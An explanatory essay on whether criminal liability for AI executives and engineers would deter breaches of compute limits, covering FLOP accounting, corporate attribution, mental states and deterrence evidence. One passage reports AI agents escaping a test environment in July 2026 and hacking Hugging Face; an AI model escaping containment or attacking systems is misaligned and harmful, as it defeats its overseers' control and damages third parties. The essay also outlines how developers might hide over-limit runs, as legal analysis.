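# Personal criminal liability of executives and engineers as a deterrent to AI violations

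## What personal criminal liability is and what it would be used to prevent

Personal criminal liability is a person's own legal responsibility for a crime. In business cases, lawyers also call it individual liability to distinguish it from corporate criminal liability, where the company itself is convicted and punished, usually with a fine. When a company breaks the law, the state can prosecute the company, the people inside it who were responsible, or both, but only people can be sent to prison.

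Under several 2026 proposals, the executives who decide what an AI developer builds and the engineers who build it could be prosecuted. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a US bill with prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies. The economist Baker (2026) argued in *On the Money* that people who manage AI companies need to face a serious risk of prosecution and jail if they let their models run wild.

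### The violations

The newest of the forbidden acts would be exceeding a compute limit, a legal cap on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using very large amounts of text or other data. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so capping it roughly limits capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, relies on such caps. It proposes to delay AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely, and to check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners do with them.

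The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nobody counts them one by one. Engineers use a rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. About two of the six go on running the model over the token and four on working out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, that gives

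6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This run would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ by a fifth. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the run would be legal. Changing one number in a settings file can therefore turn a lawful project into a crime, but the developer can calculate the total before the run starts. An inspector can estimate it from outside by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the running time.

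A developer who has exceeded the limit has a motive to commit other offences. One is hiding the run from inspectors, for instance by splitting it between data centres or logging it as ordinary customer use. Another is making a false declaration, such as signing a form that puts the total at 9 × 10²⁴ when it was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The signature helps a prosecutor who wants to charge an individual, because it identifies who made the declaration.

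Exporting controlled chips without a licence and stealing a developer's secrets are already crimes in the United States. Both are also ways to get around a compute limit. Smuggled chips can end up in a data centre that no inspector knows about, and a thief who steals a model's trained parameters does not need to do the training run.

A treaty would not by itself make any of this a crime for an individual. Treaties bind the states that join them and, with a few exceptions such as genocide and war crimes, leave each state to punish people under its own law. If the United States and China agreed on a compute limit, an engineer in either country could break it without committing a crime until the national legislature had defined the offence, the required mental state and the penalty.

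### How a company becomes guilty

A company can act only through people, so to convict it, a court has to attribute someone's conduct and state of mind to it. American and English courts differ over which people's conduct and state of mind count.

American law can hold a company criminally liable for its employees' acts under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The rule has been well established in criminal law since *New York Central R. Co. v. United States* (1909), in which the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can impute certain crimes to a corporation. Under the modern test, set out in the US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. The employee's rank does not matter, and the company can be liable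 even if it had a policy against the conduct or gained nothing from it. In a 1985 case that the Department of Justice cites, a company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company's doing well. A junior engineer who pushes a training run past the limit to impress a manager could therefore make an American developer criminally liable, even if the developer's handbook forbids exceeding the limit.

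English law has been much narrower. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* sets out the traditional test, which attributes a crime to a company only if the offender was its "directing mind and will". In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, Tesco was not convicted because the judges did not regard the manager of one shop as its directing mind. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023 and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), extended the new test to all offences from 29 June 2026. A company is now liable if a senior manager commits an offence within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run it. Hargreaves (2026) warns companies in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence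 to this form of liability.

So an offence by the head of model training would probably make an English company guilty under the senior-manager rule, but one by the junior engineer would not. For strict-liability offences, however, which require no proof of any mental state, the Crown Prosecution Service notes that English courts can already hold an employer liable for what any employee does in the course of the job. If Parliament made breaching a compute limit a strict-liability offence, English law would come close to American law on this point.

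Neither country's rule works when no human committed the crime. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe (2026) pointed out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human who did the same would have committed a series of offences, but an AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to its developer. Slabe wants a new corporate offence under which a company would be convicted for serious harm unless it proved that it took reasonable precautions. This problem mostly doesn't arise with compute limits, because somebody has to approve the budget, reserve the chips and start the run. It would arise if a developer let AI agents launch large training runs unsupervised.

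### How a person becomes guilty

The simplest way to become criminally liable is to commit the forbidden act with the required state of mind. Doing it for an employer is no excuse. People who don't commit the act themselves can also be liable. Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress, that federal law punishes people who agree to commit a crime (conspiracy) and people who take some step to help it along, intending that it succeed (aiding and abetting). An engineer who starts an illegal run, a vice-president who ordered it and an accountant who disguised the electricity bill could all stand trial for the same breach.

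Senior officers can also be criminally liable for offences their company commits. Under many English regulatory statutes, once prosecutors prove the company's offence, a director or manager is guilty too if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Consent means the officer knew the material facts and agreed to the company's conduct, which a court may infer from the circumstances. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in the United States goes further. For certain regulatory crimes, courts can convict an officer who had the power to prevent the violation, even if the officer neither took part in it nor knew of it.

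A company can be guilty of a crime even when none of its employees is. Foster describes a theory of "collective knowledge", which lets a court combine what several employees knew and attribute it all to the company. At least one federal appeals court has accepted the theory, and others have doubted it. Suppose one team at a developer knows a model's parameter count and another knows how much data it was trained on, but nobody multiplies the two to estimate the compute used. Under this theory, the company knew that the training run was over the limit. No individual knew, so only the company could be charged with a crime that requires knowledge.

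### The ladder of mental states

The hardest question in a case against an individual is usually how much the accused must have known. Lawyers call the required mental state *mens rea*, a guilty mind. US federal statutes don't define it uniformly, and courts often borrow from the Model Penal Code, a model statute legal scholars first produced in 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the Code's terms with a customer who puts a glass on a rooftop ledge. The customer is reckless if aware that someone may well knock it onto the people below, and negligent if that never occurs to them but would have occurred to a reasonable person.

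The table applies the same distinctions to AI, using a hypothetical training lead and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each successive level requires the prosecutor to prove more.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only the act | The lead files a compulsory report on a training run two days late. The reason is irrelevant. |
| Negligence | The accused missed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | The lead restarts a crashed run and forgets to add the computation already spent. The total passes the limit. |
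| Recklessness | The accused knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it | A colleague warns that the restart may well break the limit. The lead starts it without checking. |
| Knowledge | The accused knew the facts that make the act an offence | The lead has the projected total, 1.2 × 10²⁵, on screen, but wrongly believes that the law exempts research models. |
| Wilfulness | The accused also knew that the conduct was unlawful | The lead knows the total, knows that it is illegal and splits the run between two sites to conceal it. |

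The last two rungs, knowledge and wilfulness, are easy to confuse. A person can act knowingly without having heard of the law, so the training lead who believed in a research exemption would normally be guilty of a "knowing" breach. The same lead would normally not be guilty if the law required wilfulness, as US export-control law does for its crimes. Foster reports that courts usually take "wilfully" to require only an awareness that the conduct was unlawful in some general sense, but that for highly technical statutes, such as the tax code, the Supreme Court has demanded proof that the accused knew the specific legal duty. Courts might well apply the stricter reading to a compute limit with detailed accounting rules.

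Arranging not to know the facts gives executives limited protection, because every federal appeals circuit treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The prosecutor has to show that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who suspects that a run is over the limit and tells staff to stop sending compute totals fits that description, but one who is merely too busy to read the totals does not.

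Courts are wary of strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of the accused's mental state. If a federal criminal statute doesn't mention mental state, judges presume that Congress meant to require one, typically knowledge. The exception is "public welfare" offences, which involve dangerous goods or activities whose handlers should expect regulation, and which usually carry small penalties. Some lower courts have suggested that severe punishment without proof of any mental state may be unconstitutional, though the Supreme Court has never set a clear rule. Federal criminal law also rarely punishes negligence, although it does for some water-pollution offences. A legislature that wants long prison sentences for breaches of a compute limit should therefore expect prosecutors to have to prove something about what the accused knew.

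### Certainty and severity

Deterrence is about the people who have not yet broken the law, and the usual way to reason about them starts from the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of punishment.

A developer might expect to earn an extra $500 million by exceeding the limit. If the fine is $2 billion and the chance of paying it is 5%, the expected penalty is $100 million, so the developer would still expect to profit. The state can raise the expected penalty to $1 billion by making the punishment either more severe, with a $20 billion fine, or more certain, with a 50% chance of paying the original fine.

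Expected prison time is calculated the same way, so a 5% chance of 20 years and a 50% chance of two years both come to one year. They may not deter equally, because executives act on the probability they believe in, and one who feels sure of not getting caught will give little weight to any sentence. Legislators can raise a maximum sentence by changing a number in a bill, but making punishment more certain takes inspectors, chip records and witnesses who will talk. Certainty also depends on the mental state the law requires. A wilfulness standard protects people who made honest mistakes, but it also lowers the odds of convicting people whose violations were not honest mistakes.

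The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors in a policy manual that holding individuals criminally liable "may provide the strongest deterrent" against corporate wrongdoing, because a corporation can act only through individuals. This gives a reason to expect a deterrent effect but doesn't measure one. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) raises the question of whether executives of top AI companies would adopt more and stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution for what their systems did. Since a state can fine the company in any case, the question for compute limits and related offences is whether prosecuting individuals as well deters more than fining the company alone.

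## Why punish people as well as companies

The argument for individual liability usually starts with the limits of fining only companies. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) considered a crime that would earn a company $1 million and carry an 8% chance of conviction. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, but a company worth $10 million cannot pay that. Raising the fine to $100 million would not add any deterrence, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The state can avoid it by threatening individual offenders with prison.

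Even when a company can pay a fine, other people bear the cost. Shareholders lose first, then creditors, whose loans become riskier. Employees may lose their jobs when the company cuts costs, and customers may pay higher prices. Judges know this and set lower fines. The American electrical-equipment makers convicted of fixing prices in the 1950s paid an average of $16,550 each. General Electric's fine was the largest, at 0.1% of its profit.

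Fines have grown a great deal since then, but so have companies. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) cited a calculation that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their stock-market value. Standard Chartered allegedly made about $7 billion by evading US sanctions on Iran, and paid $674 million in penalties. If the chance of detection was 25%, only a $28 billion penalty would have cancelled the gain, and Coffee thinks that would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. When US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, its shares rose 1.8%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because investors often mark a company down when the scandal breaks, well before the fine.

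Even a large fine on a company may not deter the person making the decision. Coffee's 1981 article imagines a manager who can win a foreign arms contract only by paying a bribe. The manager regards a conviction as three times as bad as losing the job, but the chance of conviction is 25%, and the chance of dismissal for losing the contract is 75%. The two risks are equally bad for the manager (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1), so a little more pressure from above would make the bribe the better choice. Coffee concluded that the state has to pursue both companies and managers. If it prosecuted only managers, their superiors could go on demanding results and replace whoever got caught.

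### When a company's own discipline is enough

Chicago School economists, who apply market reasoning to law, took the opposite view, that a company fined heavily enough will discipline its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, worked out when this is true. They assume that a company must pay for all the harm its employees cause and therefore wants them to be careful. The worst it can do to a careless employee is dismiss them, withhold their pay and sue for what they own. If the employee has enough to lose, the state doesn't need to punish them as well. In one example, where the possible harm is $1 million, "enough" means $939,000 in assets that the company could collect.

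Most employees have far less. In another example, an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking precautions that cost them $2,000 in effort. The precautions are worthwhile for society because they reduce the expected harm by $15,000. But the company's heaviest sanction is to withhold about $32,300 in pay. The precautions make that loss three percentage points less likely, which is worth about $970 to the employee (0.03 × $32,300). A purely self-interested employee would therefore skip them, however much the company had to pay for the accident.

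If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the employee stands to lose about $133,300, including slightly higher pay to cover the new risk. Precautions are now worth 0.03 × $133,300, or about $4,000, to the employee, who therefore takes them. The state can impose this penalty because it can jail people who don't pay, while a company suing its employee usually can't. The company benefits too, because it saves more on accidents than it spends on the higher pay.

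A fine cannot take more than an employee owns. When fines reach that limit, Polinsky and Shavell recommend adding prison if its cost to society is low enough. They would punish only employees who fell below a set standard of care. In their model, every employee then meets the standard, so the threat of prison works without anyone being imprisoned.

All this assumes that the company wants its employees to obey the rules. A developer that expects to profit from exceeding a compute limit wants them to exceed it, and its internal discipline may push them to do so. Personal penalties would then have to give employees a reason to refuse their employer, which is harder than making them careful. In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) argues for individual liability on the related ground that employees usually commit corporate crimes for their own benefit, such as a bonus or a promotion, and may keep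 that benefit even if the company loses its profit.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a frontier developer, one of the companies building the most capable models, would gain $20 billion by exceeding a compute limit. The fine is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 30%. All these numbers are hypothetical. For the company,

expected fine = 0.3 × $1 billion = $0.3 billion,

which leaves an expected profit of $19.7 billion. The fine would have to reach $66.7 billion to cancel the gain.

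An executive who holds 1% of the gain stands to make $200 million and faces five years in prison. If detection always leads to conviction,

expected prison time = 0.3 × 5 years = 1.5 years.

On these numbers, an executive who stands to gain $200 million and faces an expected 1.5 years in prison is deterred only if avoiding a year of prison is worth more than about $133 million to them. Suppose it is worth $20 million. The expected cost of prison is then $30 million, or 15% of the executive's gain, whereas the expected fine is only 1.5% of the company's gain. Relative to the gain, prison is ten times as large a penalty as the fine, but still too small to deter the executive.

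The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of avoiding a year in prison above which the executive is deterred |
|---|---|
| Original example | $133 million |
| Only one detected breach in three leads to the executive's conviction | $400 million |
| A convicted executive also forfeits the $200 million | $93 million |
| The chance of detection is 90% | $44 million |
| The sentence is 20 years | $33 million |
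| The person's share of the gain is 0.01%, or $2 million | $1.3 million |

Whether a criminal penalty deters someone depends most on how much they personally stand to gain from the crime. Coffee argued that individuals are easier to deter than companies partly because a manager rarely gains financially from a corporate crime in any direct way. That may well be true of a salaried engineer, but not of a founder with a large shareholding. The same penalty could therefore deter the engineers who would have to carry out the breach without deterring the founder who ordered it.

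The arithmetic probably understates how much prison deters rich people. Another $200 million changes little for someone who already has $5 billion, but five years in prison are as long for a billionaire as for anyone else. A conviction also brings disgrace and may end a career. But the deterrent is weaker if executives think their own chance of getting caught is well below 30%, and those who can afford the best lawyers may be right to think so.

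A much larger company fine would also change the result. Coffee's solution to the deterrence trap was an "equity fine", which the company pays in new shares. A developer worth $500 billion could pay $66.7 billion by giving the state shares equal to about 13% of the company. It would keep its cash and so have less reason to lay off staff. If the executive's 1% were a shareholding, the fine would also cancel their expected gain, and even a short prison term would then be enough to deter them. The case for prison in this example therefore depends partly on legislators and judges being unwilling to impose a fine that large.

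### Who ends up paying a personal fine

The state could fine executives instead of imprisoning them, but someone else may pay the fine. Companies commonly promise to cover their officers' legal costs, a practice called indemnification. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse a criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes criminal fines, but it typically pays for a defence until a final judgment establishes deliberate wrongdoing. An executive who knowingly broke a compute limit should therefore end up paying the fine, but might fight the case for years while the company or its insurer pays the legal costs.

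Polinsky and Shavell would permit insurance and indemnification as long as the company and the employee together pay for the whole harm, because someone then still has a reason to prevent it. The problem in the worked example is that the company pays far too little.

A company can also pay people in advance for the risk of being punished. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a company normally has no reason to do this for deliberate crimes, because it doesn't want the crimes and employees can avoid the penalty by obeying the law. This holds only if the company doesn't profit from the crime. The developer in the example does profit, and covering a 30% risk of a $100 million personal fine would cost it $30 million out of an expected gain of $19.7 billion.

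Founders' wealth weakens fines further. Polinsky and Shavell wrote in 1993 that even the highest officers were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. A $10 million fine would ruin such an officer but would take 0.2% of the wealth of a founder with $5 billion.

Nobody can serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf, and no insurer can give back the years. A company could still pay a manager to take the risk. In theory, a manager who would pay $10 million to avoid a year in prison should accept 1.5 expected years for $15 million. But a written promise to pay would be strong evidence of a conspiracy, and no court would enforce it, so the manager would have to rely on the word of an employer that had just proposed a crime.

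### The case made in autumn 2026

Two commentators applied these arguments to AI in autumn 2026. One was Tsetis, a co-founder of the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and an investor in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) complains that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public, while any fine is "just another line item" for the company. The article's more original claim is that managers who face personal liability worry about what a safety checklist has left out, make sure bad news reaches them early, and become more willing to delay a product.

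This is one founder's recollection, from an industry where companies sell physical products and can test them before sale. Tsetis also has money at stake, but it is unclear whether personal liability would help or hurt that interest, since it might slow AI companies down or, as Tsetis argues, win them public trust. The proposal is narrower than its headline, covering leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

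The economist Baker wants AI executives to face a serious risk of jail. *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker, 2026) calls criminal liability the "simplest route" to controlling AI companies. Baker doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or to prosecute its developers, and looks to state prosecutors to use existing laws. The article's hypothetical cases include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and another that falsifies data from a drug trial.

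Baker compares AI executives who press ahead without safeguards to drunk drivers. The comparison supports a compute limit better than it supports Baker's own examples. Drunk driving is an offence whether or not the driver hits anyone, and a developer who exceeds a compute limit would likewise be guilty before any harm occurred. In Baker's traffic example, however, the prosecutor would have to wait for the crash and then prove that a particular executive's choices caused it.

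### What company liability does better

Prosecuting only individuals would leave the company with its profit and a reason to help hide the breach. Arlen and Kraakman add that employees often can't pay a penalty that matches the harm, that the state finds it expensive to catch and imprison them, and that people don't always weigh risks rationally. Making the company liable as well gives it a reason to police itself, which can work in four ways:

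- It punishes employees itself, often more cheaply than the state can.
- It makes breaches harder to commit, for instance with software that stops a training run at the limit.
- It looks for breaches and reports them, so that offenders are likelier to face prosecution.
- It makes its internal threats believable, because employees can see that a breach would cost the company money.

Looking for breaches and reporting them probably matters most. Arlen notes that the authorities alone detect only a small fraction of corporate misconduct, and that companies are better placed to find it and identify who was responsible. In the worked example, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 90% deterred the executive almost as much as quadrupling the sentence. Company liability also covers crimes that are hard to attribute to one person. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017) observes that the collective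 actions of a company's managers, sometimes called its culture, can cause crime.

Self-policing can backfire on a company, however. If it pays the same fine whether or not it reports a breach, every internal investigation raises its risk of punishment. Hamdani and Klement show that harsh penalties on professional firms, such as accounting firms, can discourage monitoring. The usual remedy is a heavy fine with a large reduction for companies that report themselves. Personal liability complicates this remedy, because an executive who ordered an illegal training run may also decide whether the company reports it. A lower fine for the company gives that executive little reason to report if they expect to go to prison. Self-reporting should therefore work better against engineers and middle managers than against founders, unless someone independent of the founders can make the report.

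Personal liability may also burden people who obey the law. Managers could demand higher pay for the risk, or turn down useful projects. Polinsky and Shavell attribute this excess caution mainly to legal error, because an employee who fears a mistaken conviction will do more than the law requires. The pay increase need not be large. If an honest executive faced a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly spending five years in prison, and valued avoiding each of those years at $10 million, fair compensation would be $50,000 a year.

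Excess caution could be a bigger problem, and how big depends on the rule. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a nervous training lead might plan every run for 8 × 10²⁴ and give up a fifth of the computation the law allows. A regulator worried about dangerous models might gladly accept that loss. Making it a crime to fund a safety team "inadequately", one of the failings on Tsetis's list, would lead to more excess caution, because no executive could calculate in advance how much spending was enough.

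## What is known about whether the threat of prison changes managers' conduct

The calculations in the previous section assume that managers respond to the threat of prison. Research has not settled whether they do. Many researchers have studied whether law enforcement reduces corporate crime, but few have separated the effect of personal liability from the effects of everything else the authorities were doing at the time. American antitrust prosecutors nevertheless treat the matter as settled. In a speech titled *Charting New Waters in International Cartel Prosecutions*, Hammond (2006), a senior official of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called it "indisputable" that jailing the people responsible is the best deterrent to price-fixing.

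### What carries over from street crime

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes from recent reviews of this research that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin cite studies that consistently find less crime where there are more police. They tentatively infer that long sentences, such as those under California's "three strikes" law, are hard to justify as a deterrent, and that governments could probably reduce crime at no extra cost by moving money from prisons to policing.

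The expected-penalty formula gives the certainty and severity of punishment equal weight, whereas Nagin found that certainty deters more. If that finding holds for executives, tripling the chance of detection in the previous section's worked example would deter them more than quadrupling the sentence, although the formula predicts it would deter them slightly less.

Nagin's conclusion may not hold in full for managers. The research on severity is largely about making long sentences longer, whereas the choice of penalty for managers is often between a fine and a year or two in prison. His conclusion is a reason to doubt that 20 years would deter a manager much more than two, but it doesn't show that two years would deter no better than a fine.

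Managers may also be easier to deter than street offenders. Hammond describes price-fixing as a premeditated crime by highly educated executives who weigh the risks against the rewards. An arrest can also end a manager's career, even if the sentence is short. But Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2012), in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, warn that people inside companies tend to give too much weight to immediate gains and to be too optimistic about escaping detection. Enforcement is also less visible to managers than police patrols are to burglars, and a manager may go years without meeting an inspector.

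### Pooled studies of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and even those results were inconsistent across studies. Combining several kinds of intervention reduced offending by both individuals and companies more consistently.

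*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the review, reports the averages in detail. The table gives the main averages from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a standardised difference is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean less crime.

| Approach | Whose offending | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
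|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Companies | 5 | Difference of 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | Correlation of 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | Individuals | 2 | Correlation of 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy | Companies | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Companies | 8 | Difference of 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
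| Mixed | Individuals | 5 | Correlation of 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Mixed | Companies | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions had no significant effect on individuals, but this is weak evidence that they don't work. The confidence interval extends to 0.14, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of mixed approaches. Even mixed approaches had little effect, as their correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Regulatory policy has both the best and the worst result in the table, depending on how the researchers measured it.

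None of these averages isolates the effect of personal liability. "Punitive sanctions" covers arrest, fines and the likelihood of prosecution, according to the Justice Department's summary of the review, so it mixes threats against people with threats against companies. "Individuals" in the table are the people whose offending the researchers measured, regardless of whom the law threatened. Simpson and colleagues found too few studies to estimate how new laws affect individuals.

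The true effects may also be smaller than the averages, because less rigorous designs found stronger deterrence where Simpson and colleagues could compare them, and so did older studies in nearly every category. Braithwaite (2016), responding to the later review in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised its diligence with "a tricky meta-analysis" but thought most of its tests had limits.

### Asking managers what they would do

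A scenario survey can isolate the effect of personal liability more cleanly. The researcher writes a short story in which a manager has the chance to break the law, varies its details at random and asks participants how likely they would be to break the law in the manager's position. In a survey about compute limits, half the participants might read that the law punishes only the company, while the other half read that the manager could also go to prison. If everything else were the same on average, any difference in the answers would come from the threat of prison.

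Werden and colleagues cite a 1996 survey by Paternoster and Sally Simpson, one of the criminologists behind the reviews, as evidence that potential white-collar offenders calculate costs and benefits but also care whether the conduct is wrong. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) tested a similar model on a sample of US managers. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on how likely the managers said they were to offend. Their answers depended instead on how unethical they thought the act was and on what they expected to happen if other people connected them with it, even without formal punishment.

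Legal threats still seemed to work indirectly, by changing managers' moral judgments and their expectations of those informal consequences. A manager might think worse of exceeding a compute limit because it is a crime, and might expect colleagues to do the same. If so, making the breach a crime could provide much of the deterrence, and a longer sentence might add little. Obedience to authority also affected managers' intentions, which matters for an engineer whose boss orders an illegal run. But the finding is about legal threats in general, so it doesn't show whether adding prison to a fine would deter more violations.

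Stated intentions are also a poor measure of conduct. Participants have no bonus at stake and no superior waiting for an answer, and some will not admit that they would commit a crime. The scenario presents the illegal choice explicitly, whereas a real manager may reach it through a series of small compromises. The surveys are better at showing which considerations matter to managers than at predicting how many would offend.

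### Prison for price-fixing

US law has allowed prison for price-fixing since 1890, but Werden and colleagues report that nobody served time for it in the first seventy years. Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to three in 1974 and to ten in 2004.

In the 2006 speech, Hammond described cartels (groups of companies that secretly agree on prices) that operated in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but not in the United States. Their members already sold in the United States, and for some it was the largest and potentially most profitable market. They told investigators that they had not extended the cartel there because they didn't want to go to jail. Hammond added that defendants often offered to pay larger fines in return for less prison time, but never to serve more time for a smaller fine.

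The offers show that people who have been caught fear prison more than fines, but not that they thought about prison before they broke the law. The border story is better evidence, because the same executives behaved differently in two markets. However, they may also have feared lawsuits, since American victims of a cartel can sue for three times their losses. Werden and colleagues note that no other country has extensive experience with both prison and private lawsuits. The executives named prison as their reason, but they were speaking to investigators whose goodwill they may have needed. Hammond also doesn't say how many cartels stopped at the border and how many crossed it.

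Secret recordings from the 1990s show members of the lysine cartel, which fixed prices for an animal-feed additive, mocking antitrust enforcers on three continents. Price-fixing already carried up to three years in prison in the United States. Hammond (2010), in *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades*, explains that the cartel's members had no fear of detection, perhaps because nobody had ever caught and prosecuted such a large global cartel. Their conduct is consistent with Nagin's finding that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

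Prison then became much more likely. By Hammond's figures, courts jailed an average of 37% of the Antitrust Division's defendants in the 1990s and 80% in 2009. Snyder, another Division official, said in a later speech, *Individual Accountability for Antitrust Crimes*, that the average prison sentence rose from eight months in the 1990s to 24 months in 2010–2015. Meanwhile, the number of companies prosecuted fell from 480 in the 1990s to 220 in the following decade.

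That fall might mean that prison was deterring cartels, but the Division had also shifted its resources to larger, international cases. Total corporate fines rose from $1.6 billion in the first decade to $4.2 billion in the second, and after 1993 better terms for companies that confessed first made detection more likely. The 2004 law that raised the maximum prison term also raised the maximum corporate fine tenfold, to $100 million. Researchers can't separate the effects of these changes using these totals, and they can't count the cartels that never formed. Bos, Davies and Ormosi, in *The deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, point out that very little is known about such cartels, and that the cartels the authorities catch may not be typical.

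### Accounting and environmental law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is a close model for a signed declaration of training compute. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20. But the same Act also created a regulator for auditors, made companies assess their internal controls and protected whistleblowers, so simply comparing accounts before and after 2002 would measure the combined effect of all these changes, including the threat of prison.

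US water-pollution law also changed in several ways at once. In 1987 Congress made knowing violations of the Clean Water Act a felony, so managers who were personally responsible faced a more serious charge. It also raised the maximum civil fine from $10,000 to $25,000 a day and let the Environmental Protection Agency impose some penalties without going to court. If rivers became cleaner afterwards, personal liability would be only one of several possible reasons.

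### South Korea's law on workplace deaths

South Korea provides a better test because its law, in force since January 2022, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees until January 2024. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, chief executives and other responsible officers can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won if someone dies at work and the company's safety system was inadequate. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Industrial accidents law now applicable to small businesses* (2024) puts the maximum fine at $750,000.

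In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee used national accident statistics for 2017–2023 to compare how rates changed in companies the Act covered and in those it exempted (a difference-in-differences analysis). Injuries and deaths did not fall significantly more in the covered companies. Rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction, but one significant result among several industries and outcomes could easily be due to chance.

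The comparison group makes this study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because deaths were already falling before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that deaths per 100,000 workers fell from 15.56 in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6% a year. Crediting the Act with all of any later fall would ignore this trend. Later figures are also hard to interpret. The Korean news outlet Bizhankook reports that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023, so fewer deaths on building sites may simply reflect less building. *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* (Kim, 2026) reports that total deaths in the first quarter of 2026 fell by 17.5% from a year earlier, even as deaths in manufacturing rose sharply.

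Two years may have been too short for the Act to work. The first two convictions came only in April 2023, so for most of the period studied, managers had not seen anyone go to prison. One chief executive received a suspended sentence and the other a year in prison, a difference Asia Business Daily attributes to the second executive's record of safety offences. Small companies also knew that the Act would soon cover them and may have improved safety early, which would hide some of its effect. And because the Act punishes companies as well as their officers, even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown that personal liability was the cause.

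Some Korean companies seem to have protected their executives instead of their workers. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that staff spend their time on paperwork to shield the chief executive from blame. That is a predictable response to a law that makes executives' liability depend on their safety systems. A compute limit is harder to evade this way, because a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ however well the company documents its precautions, although a developer could still falsify the total.

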